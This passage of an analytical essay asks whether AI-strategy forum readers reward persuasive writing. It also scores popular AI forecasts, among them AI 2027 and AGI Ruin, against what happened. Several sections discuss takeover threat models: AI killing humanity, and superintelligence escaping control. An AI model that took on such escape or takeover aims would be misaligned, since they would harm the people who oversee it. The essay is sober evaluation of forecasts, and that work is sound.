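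How a question is asked may matter more than either side's arguments. The researchers also surveyed several hundred members of the public, whose median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 2 percent. When the researchers showed the same people a list of rare events with their true probabilities and asked again, the median fell to one in 30 million, although nobody had offered any argument about AI. Some people picked the lowest number on the list, perhaps to say they thought the risk was very small. The superforecasters and experts didn't take this test, so it isn't clear how far their estimates would have moved.

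### What the 2025 check found

Participants also forecast what would happen within a few years, and by 2025 the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate overall, and both were far more accurate than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Many of the questions were about unlikely events or slow trends, which such rules predict well. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's.

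Both groups underestimated AI. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what actually happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
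| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better on these four questions, so if persuasion lowered their extinction estimates, it moved them towards the group that had underestimated AI more. That doesn't show that their original 6 percent was nearer the truth, because a system can win a mathematics medal without being dangerous, and the argument over extinction is largely about what happens after AI becomes powerful.

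The check also compared people's short-range accuracy with their estimates of long-term risk, and the correlations were all close to zero. A good record on the 38 questions therefore gives readers no reason yet to prefer either side on extinction. The most obvious independent check on a persuasive forum writer is to look up how their short-range forecasts turned out, but readers may learn little from this about the writer's long-range views. The next large group of questions will have answers in 2030.

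In a follow-up, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed even more. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent, and the sceptics put it at 0.12 percent. The institute asked them to find questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds the most. Readers of AI strategy could similarly ask what an essay's author expects to see in the next few years that someone who disagrees does not. The two sides were much closer on a broader set of bad outcomes within 1,000 years, to which the worried group gave a 40 percent chance and the sceptics 30 percent, so much of the dispute was about timing.

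### An experiment that could clear the voters

Researchers could adapt the planted-error experiment proposed earlier for economics papers to test whether forum voters judge posts by appearances. They could ask authors for unpublished drafts on AI strategy and prepare two altered versions of each, one with better prose and the same argument, and one with the same prose but without a step the argument needs. They would show each reader one version at random, hide the author's name from half the readers, and ask everyone to vote as they would on the forum. Readers would also give their own view on the question before reading, to show how much agreement affects votes.

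| Change to the essay | If voters go by appearances | If voters go by reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Better prose, same argument | Score rises | Score hardly changes |
| Author's name hidden | Well-known authors lose votes | Score hardly changes |
| Argument broken, same prose | Score hardly changes | Score falls |

Finding no rise for the edited essays would be much more informative than finding one, which would be ambiguous, as it was for the economics papers. If editing, names and prior agreement all made almost no difference, the second premise would be false for these readers, and the argument that the forums select for persuasion would lose its main support.

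Showing that an effect is almost zero takes a lot of votes. To estimate the effect of editing to within 0.1 standard deviations, with 95 percent confidence, the researchers would need about 770 votes on edited essays and 770 on originals, if each vote came from a different person. The latest completed round of LessWrong's Annual Review had 363 voters, so each of them would have to judge at least four essays. Regular readers might also recognise an author's style with the name removed, and people who know they are in a study may read more carefully than usual. The forums could avoid that last problem by running the test on their own front pages, with the authors' consent, much as LessWrong did when it compared recommendation systems.

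Years ago, a LessWrong user proposed a cruder version, which was to open a new account, fill it with fluent nonsense and see how much karma it earned. The user thought the test would probably take too much of the tester's time and do too much harm to the site's quality. It would also have shown only whether nonsense can score well, not how a sound essay would score in comparison. The randomised version would compare the two directly. If removing a key step lowered an essay's votes more than professional editing raised them, that would be good evidence that voters follow the argument, at least when readers can find the flaw.

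## Four widely read AI forecasts and how they turned out

Readers can now check some of the AI forecasts they voted on against what happened. Four widely read ones are a story, a bet, a list of warnings and a month-by-month scenario. Each came with a view on how worried people should be, and that view is harder to check than the forecast.

### *What 2026 Looks Like*

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out, Daniel Kokotajlo, then at a research group called the Center on Long-Term Risk, posted *What 2026 looks like*, a story about AI's next five years. He wrote a history of 2022, assumed it had happened, wrote a history of 2023, and so on (Kokotajlo, 2021). In the story, companies sell chatbots that are fun but unreliable, and in 2024 the largest training run uses about 5 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. In 2025 AI systems improve by running for longer in "bureaucracies", in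 which several copies of a model call on one another and check each other's work. Useful AI assistants arrive in 2026. Meanwhile, AI-made propaganda and censorship divide the internet into rival territories.

Nearly every sentence in the story is a flat statement in the present tense, with no probabilities. In the much more modest introduction, Kokotajlo wrote that he had made many things up to reach this level of detail and fully expected the real world to diverge quickly from the story. He also invited anyone who later held the errors against him to find an equally detailed story written in 2021 that was more accurate.

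In his introduction to *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo called the essay his most popular blog post. People he knew at Anthropic and OpenAI told him at the time that it seemed about right. The researcher Katja Grace pointed out that he had exaggerated how many Americans get their news from social media. He later added a note saying he had planned to continue the story with an AI takeover in 2027. Much of the discussion that followed was about whether machines could take Mercury apart to build solar collectors without breaking the laws of thermodynamics.

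In the note, Kokotajlo also said he thought many people who expected powerful AI to be more than 20 years away had found his story plausible without noticing that the abilities in it would, if real, mean that a takeover was close. If he is right, these readers found each year's events believable without accepting what they implied, and no vote could reveal that mistake.

In February 2025, an outside reader graded 35 of the story's claims about 2022 to 2024. The table uses the yearly figures from that evaluation, *Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025), which wrongly totals the last two columns as 8 and 6.

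| Year | Right | Ambiguous or partly right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 |

The grader spent about an hour and relied mostly on intuition. Some of the claims were vague, such as "the hype is building", which makes them easier to mark right. But the grader rated difficulty too, and the most impressive successes were specific, such as the predictions that AI revenue would cover training costs within about a year and of the size of the largest training run. The bad misses included a claim that new chip factories would end the chip shortage in 2024. Technical claims seemed more accurate than claims about society.

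Kokotajlo reached a similar verdict in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026), an interview with the magazine Asterisk. He was right that AI assistants would become useful around 2026 and that chatbots would work for longer before answering. He had expected hundreds of millions of people to use them, but said the true figure was already billions. He accepted that he had probably been wrong about propaganda, though he thought it might have happened without anyone being able to see it.

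He was also wrong about how companies would build AI agents. In the story, they train language models on games, especially the negotiation game Diplomacy. A good Diplomacy program did appear in 2022, but it did not lead to the later agents, which companies trained on mathematics, coding and web research.

One prediction in the story is that by 2025 an AI will have written most of a LessWrong post that earns more than 100 karma. Neither Kokotajlo nor his interviewer, Clara Collier, remembered this happening, but it is hard to be sure because models have helped write some popular posts.

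In *Introducing AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander says of Kokotajlo's essay, "He got it all right", and immediately lists exceptions. Alexander was by then Kokotajlo's co-author, so his praise is not independent. The most important part of what Kokotajlo had in mind, a takeover in 2027 and explosive technological change between 2027 and 2029, is still unresolved.

### The bet against short timelines

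In April 2022 a post argued that there was at least a 30 percent chance of extremely dangerous AI within three to seven years, and that the leaders of effective altruism should now sound the alarm. The researchers Barnett and Besiroglu thought this greatly overstated the case. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, they listed seven milestones and offered to bet up to $1,000 that no more than one would happen by a set date.

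They offered even odds for 1 January 2026. For 1 January 2030, a person who accepted would risk $3 to win $1, which makes sense only for someone at least 75 percent sure that two or more milestones will happen in time. A commenter pointed out that the alarmed author had claimed only a 30 percent chance of something more extreme, so someone could agree with that author and still sensibly refuse the bet. Matthew Barnett expected to lose the 2030 bet but offered it because he needed only a 25 percent chance of winning to break even.

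The post was short and contained only the terms and a table of detailed rules for deciding whether each milestone had happened, with no arguments about AI. The alarmed author retracted the original post, partly because the bet was a better example of constructive discussion. On 16 April 2025, Barnett's author page showed 199 points and 120 comments for the bet. Several commenters complained that readers were treating it as an argument. One was bothered that both the bet and the alarm had so many upvotes, and thought people were cheering for their own side. Another said moderators had given the bet an advantage by putting it on the front page but not the alarm.

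Only two people completed a bet, for $500 against $500 on 2026 and $500 against $1,500 on 2030. Some who expected AGI soon said they held back because money is worth little to someone who expects a catastrophe before the bet pays out. The other bettor can get round this by paying the pessimist in advance and collecting the money, with interest, if the world survives.

Within months of the bet, in the summer of 2022, a Google model did far better than Barnett had expected on MATH, a set of competition problems, and he lowered his estimated chance of winning the 2026 bet to about 50 percent. He later reviewed each milestone and decided the bet had been a mistake. He conceded in March 2023 and Tamay Besiroglu conceded that December, long before either deadline, and both paid. The table summarizes Barnett's review.

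| Milestone | Barnett's later comment |
|---|---|
| Over 80 percent on every subject in MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test | Guessing earns 25 percent, and the trend pointed above 90 percent within a few years |
| A training run of over 10³⁰ operations, or on hardware worth $1 billion | Computing power was doubling every six months, which would be fast enough |
| Over 90 percent on MATH without a calculator | About 80 percent of the problems need only routine methods |
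| Over 80 percent on the hardest problems in APPS, a programming test | Incorrect programs could pass the test |
| A gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad | Probably easier than he had been led to believe |
| A robot that unloads a dishwasher reliably at close to human speed | He still thought they had been right about this |
| Tesla cars making under one major mistake per 100,000 miles | Many human drivers manage it, and he hadn't realised how low the bar was |

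Barnett could have found most of these problems before posting. He downloaded the MATH problems only after Google's result, and found that an ordinary algebra program could solve many of them. The earlier record on the test, 6.9 percent, came from a small, outdated model, so it was weak evidence of what larger models could do. The detailed rules made the bet look carefully researched, but the authors had not checked how hard the tests were, and most readers hadn't either. In a comment on the prediction market *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, a user who appears to be Barnett gives two causes: his AI timelines were too long, and he had not thought carefully about the milestones.

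A reader who looked back about three years after the bet found that the mathematics and benchmark milestones had all been met, but the two involving the physical world had not. The reader thought the original alarm had been right and the criticism of it wrong. The outcome shows that AI improved faster than the two researchers expected on most of the tests they chose, but it doesn't establish the reader's conclusion, because sounding an alarm could still have been useless or harmful. As someone replied, the alarmed author had not proposed any concrete action.

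### *AGI Ruin*

In June 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky, LessWrong's founder, published a list of reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone. His central claim is that people have to succeed on their first try at aligning an AI system capable of killing everyone, because a failure would leave nobody alive to learn from it. His standard for success is modest. According to *Summary of "AGI Ruin"*, he counts an AI as aligned if it doesn't cause an existential catastrophe.

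*AGI Ruin* is among the most confident and least polished posts in the field. Yudkowsky says in it that he tried several times to write a well-organised version, failed, and settled for "a poorly organized list of individual rants". The summary's author also found it longer and less organised than he would have liked. LessWrong readers still voted it one of the highest-scoring posts in the site's history.

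The score is evidence against the simplest version of the idea that readers upvote good prose, but it doesn't show why they upvoted this post. Yudkowsky was the most famous author on the site, he sounded certain, and many readers already shared some of his fears. The post also collected arguments he had previously scattered across many places, which would be a good reason to upvote it.

Paul Christiano, another leading alignment researcher, replied within weeks with *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, which he said he had written in the same rambling style. He agreed that AI could well take control from humanity and that the world was not ready, but thought Yudkowsky was far too confident. One of his main objections was that researchers can learn a lot from weaker AI systems that fail without killing anyone, even if they get only one attempt with the most dangerous ones. He also expected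 AI to help with alignment research before it became powerful enough to take over. His reply scored about as highly as the original, so readers rewarded two opposing arguments.

In the EA Forum post *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Ben Garfinkel of GovAI argued that many people deferred too much to Yudkowsky's estimate of AI risk. He pointed out that as a young man Yudkowsky had predicted that nanotechnology might soon cause human extinction, and had thought that his own small team had a good chance of building AGI by about 2010. Critics replied that Garfinkel had picked out the failures and left out successes, such as taking AI risk seriously long before most researchers did. Without a list of everything Yudkowsky had predicted, neither side could say how often he had been right.

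Events since 2022 have settled almost none of the claims in *AGI Ruin*, because most of them concern an AI system that doesn't exist yet. The deaths it warns of haven't happened, but both Yudkowsky and Christiano would expect none before such a system arrives.

In late 2021, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky discussed whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano put the probability below 8 percent, and Yudkowsky put it above 16 percent. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Someone who had considered the two men's views of AI progress equally likely to be right, and who takes their forecasts as exactly 8 and 16 percent, should now give Yudkowsky's view a probability of 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.08), or about 67 percent. The result concerns how suddenly AI improves, which is one part of their dispute, and is little evidence about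 whether alignment will fail. Both men had thought a gold medal was unlikely.

### *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* is a scenario published in April 2025 by Kokotajlo and four co-authors. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI learns to do all the work of its best programmers in early 2027, then speeds up AI research until superintelligence arrives by the end of that year. In one ending, AI kills humanity. The authors presented this as plausible, not certain, and Alexander's announcement was subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated".

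*AI 2027* is by far the most polished of the four pieces. Its website has charts that change as the reader scrolls, and the authors credit Alexander with rewriting their material in an engaging style. Collier told Kokotajlo that parts of it had struck her and many others as science fiction. He replied that writing a complete story can show the writer that something is more or less plausible than it seemed, and that it gives people who are talking past each other something concrete to disagree about. He has also said that the team cut many subplots and interesting ideas, and that the result was more cautious than his 2021 essay.

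On 10 July 2026, a list of links below Kokotajlo's 2021 essay showed 697 points for the LessWrong version of *AI 2027* and 51 for a copy that someone else had posted on the EA Forum eight days after the original. The text was the same, so the difference must have come from the audience, the timing or the name of the person posting. The February 2025 post that checked the 2021 essay had 79 points on the same list.

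#### titotal's critique

Two months after publication, a writer called titotal published a long critique of the mathematics behind the scenario's dates. One of the authors' models starts from the length of task that AI can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need. This time horizon had been doubling at a fairly steady rate. The authors thought it might speed up, with each doubling taking 10 percent less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes T months, then all the doublings that will ever happen take:

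T + 0.9T + 0.81T + … = T / (1 − 0.9) = 10T

If the first doubling takes 4 months, the time horizon becomes infinite after 40 months, whatever its starting length. Going from a horizon of h to one of H takes n = log₂(H/h) doublings, which last 10T(1 − 0.9ⁿ) months in total, where T is the length of the first doubling in months. The table shows how long this takes when H is a month of work (167 hours) and T is 4. These numbers illustrate the model's structure and are not the authors' own.

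| Horizon at the start | Steady doubling every 4 months | Each doubling 10 percent quicker |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 38 months | 25 months |
| 15 seconds | 61 months | 32 months |

Starting from a horizon 60 times shorter adds 24 months to the steady forecast but only 7 to the accelerating one. This illustrates one of titotal's main complaints, that the model would predict powerful AI soon even if present-day AI were far weaker than it is. titotal also argued that the curve fitted past data badly, and that a graph the authors had shared did not show what their model predicted.

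The authors accepted several corrections, including the one about the graph, but defended the accelerating curve. They argued that an AI able to do anything a person can would in effect have an unlimited time horizon, so a curve that reaches infinity in a finite time is less absurd than it looks. They released a new model in December 2025.

#### The authors' own grading

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared the scenario's claims about 2025 with events. They estimated that progress on measurable quantities had moved at about 65 percent of the predicted speed. Here are some of the comparisons:

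| Quantity | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| A company reaches a $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's advantage over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The 65 percent figure depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which grew mostly as expected. Taken individually, the predictions give a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84 percent. The authors preferred to average within each category first, so that computing power would not dominate, which gave between 58 and 66 percent.

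At 0.65 times the scenario's pace, the 21 months from April 2025 to the start of 2027 become about 32, so the acceleration of AI research would start in late 2027 and end in superintelligence in mid-2029. Eli Lifland and Kokotajlo put this period slightly later, from mid-2028 to mid-2030, because they expect growth in computing power and staff to slow. Their personal median forecasts for an AI that fully automates coding were also later, 2029 for Kokotajlo and the early 2030s for Lifland.

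The authors graded themselves and judged most of their descriptive predictions to be on pace, but some of these predictions were vague. In a comment, one reader asked what they had meant by saying that companies would update their models "frequently", and also said that no company is clearly in the lead any more.

Reality fell furthest short of the forecast in how much AI speeds up AI research, partly because the starting estimate was too high. The AI Futures Project, the authors' organisation, said in a comment that it had overestimated this effect in early 2025, before METR published a trial in which programmers took longer when they could use AI tools. In a later exchange on the newsletter Second Thoughts, from no later than May 2026, one of the authors said revenue was even further ahead of the scenario than it had been at the time of grading. The main prediction, superintelligence by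 the end of 2027, is still open.

### A wrong model and a wrong forecast

The grading also found that progress on time horizons was 1.04 times as fast as on a central path through the April 2025 model, which titotal had criticised, and 0.66 times as fast as on the mistaken graph. People who relied on the graph would have thought AI was falling well behind the forecast, although the model had been almost exactly right so far.

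This doesn't vindicate the model. Lifland and Kokotajlo selected the path because it reaches fully automated coding in March 2027, and its disputed feature, the speeding up of doublings, has had little time to matter. In the example above, ten months bring 2.5 doublings at a steady rate and about 2.7 if they speed up. The speedup makes the horizon only about 17 percent longer, which is too small a difference for today's measurements to detect reliably. The two curves differ clearly only later, so a steady curve could have passed the same test.

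A flawed model can therefore produce a good forecast, at least for a while. The 2021 essay predicted useful AI agents at about the right time but got the method of building them wrong. Barnett's reasoning may have been sound even though he lost his bet. He expected a long wait mainly because he thought AI would do well on tests many years before it transformed the economy, and the bet did not cover that delay. He still expected a long gap after moving his median date for a radical transformation of human life from about 2070 to 2047.

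To learn from a scored forecast, readers need to know which step in the reasoning the outcome tested. A forecast can be right through luck or because two errors cancelled out. It can also be wrong because of a careless detail, such as the choice of the MATH benchmark, in an otherwise sound argument.

Advice is harder still. The table separates what events have tested in each piece from what they have left open.

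| Piece | Tested so far | Not tested |
|---|---|---|
| *What 2026 Looks Like* | 19 of 35 claims about 2022–2024 right, 9 ambiguous or partly right | The AI takeover he had planned for the next part |
| The bet | Lost, with both authors conceding early | Whether leaders should have sounded the alarm |
| *AGI Ruin* | Almost nothing | Whether people get only one try, and what they should do about it |
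| *AI 2027* | 2025 progress at about 65 percent of the predicted speed | Whether superintelligence arrives by the end of 2027 or escapes control |

As with Anthropic's lead, nobody can observe what would have happened if people had acted differently. If superintelligence does arrive in 2027, most people will have had less time than they thought, but a reader would still have to decide whether the right response was to build safer AI faster, stop building it, or do something else.

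### What four famous posts can't show

The four cases can rule out some general claims. A confident, badly organised post can earn one of the highest scores on LessWrong, so high-scoring posts aren't always well written. A detailed story about AI can be more than half right three years ahead, so popular forecasts are not all empty rhetoric. The bet had 199 points and a careful list of criteria, but its predictions were nearly all wrong.

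Four cases are too few to show how often popular forecasts turn out well. If three of the four turned out well, a 95 percent confidence interval for the share of all popular forecasts that do would run from about 19 to 99 percent. The four pieces also differ so much that "turned out well" means something different for each.

People pay more attention to a forecast after it succeeds, which makes the problem worse. Suppose 50 people had each written a story in 2021 about the next five years of AI, and each had a 5 percent chance of looking prescient by luck. The chance that at least one would look prescient is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92 percent, and readers in 2026 would be discussing that one. Luck probably doesn't fully explain Kokotajlo's success, since he got many separate details right. But few people took up his invitation to write rival stories, so there are few to compare his with.

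Famous forecasts also attract more graders, while forecasts with few points and no comments seem to attract none. *Situational Awareness: a two-year scorecard* (2026) checks a 2024 essay that predicted AGI by 2027, and notes that two other people had already evaluated the same essay. It rates three of the essay's eight main predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, and the rest as open or too early to grade. It also states in advance what evidence would change each verdict, which makes it harder for the grader to shift the standards later.

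A fair sample would include every post about the future of AI from a given period, both above and below a karma cutoff. Researchers would extract the claims before the outcomes were known, so that hindsight couldn't affect which sentences they counted as predictions. They would hide each post's author and score from the people extracting and grading the claims. They would also have to record how many checkable claims each post contains, because an author who never commits to anything would otherwise never be marked wrong.

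People can no longer do this for old posts without hindsight. A language model whose training data ended before a post appeared would have no information about the outcomes, but current models make mistakes. In *Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far*, OpenAI's o3-mini proposed 29 predictions from Kokotajlo's essay, and the human grader accepted 23. Some of the others merged several claims or had invented dates. The model was worse at judging whether predictions had come true. Its scores differed from the human grader's by an average of 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 2, and it graded a prediction about 2030, which was still in the future.

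Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a 2025 survey that asked people to predict benchmark scores and company revenues. On average, they expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified to be 88 percent by the end of the year, when the actual best was 81 percent, and they underestimated the leading AI companies' combined revenue by about half. Because the survey collected new forecasts, its results don't depend on which predictions became famous. But it covers what people answer when asked, while forum votes apply to what people choose to write.

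Such a study would have to be large. Suppose that 60 percent of the claims in high-karma posts came true, and 50 percent of those in low-karma posts. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need about 385 claims from each group. Claims from the same post tend to be right or wrong together, because they depend on the same view of AI. If each post had five claims with a correlation of 0.3 between them, the study would need about 850 claims, or 170 posts, from each group. LessWrong alone gets thousands of posts a year, so there would be enough posts, but people would have to read them, write down the claims, and wait to see which came true.
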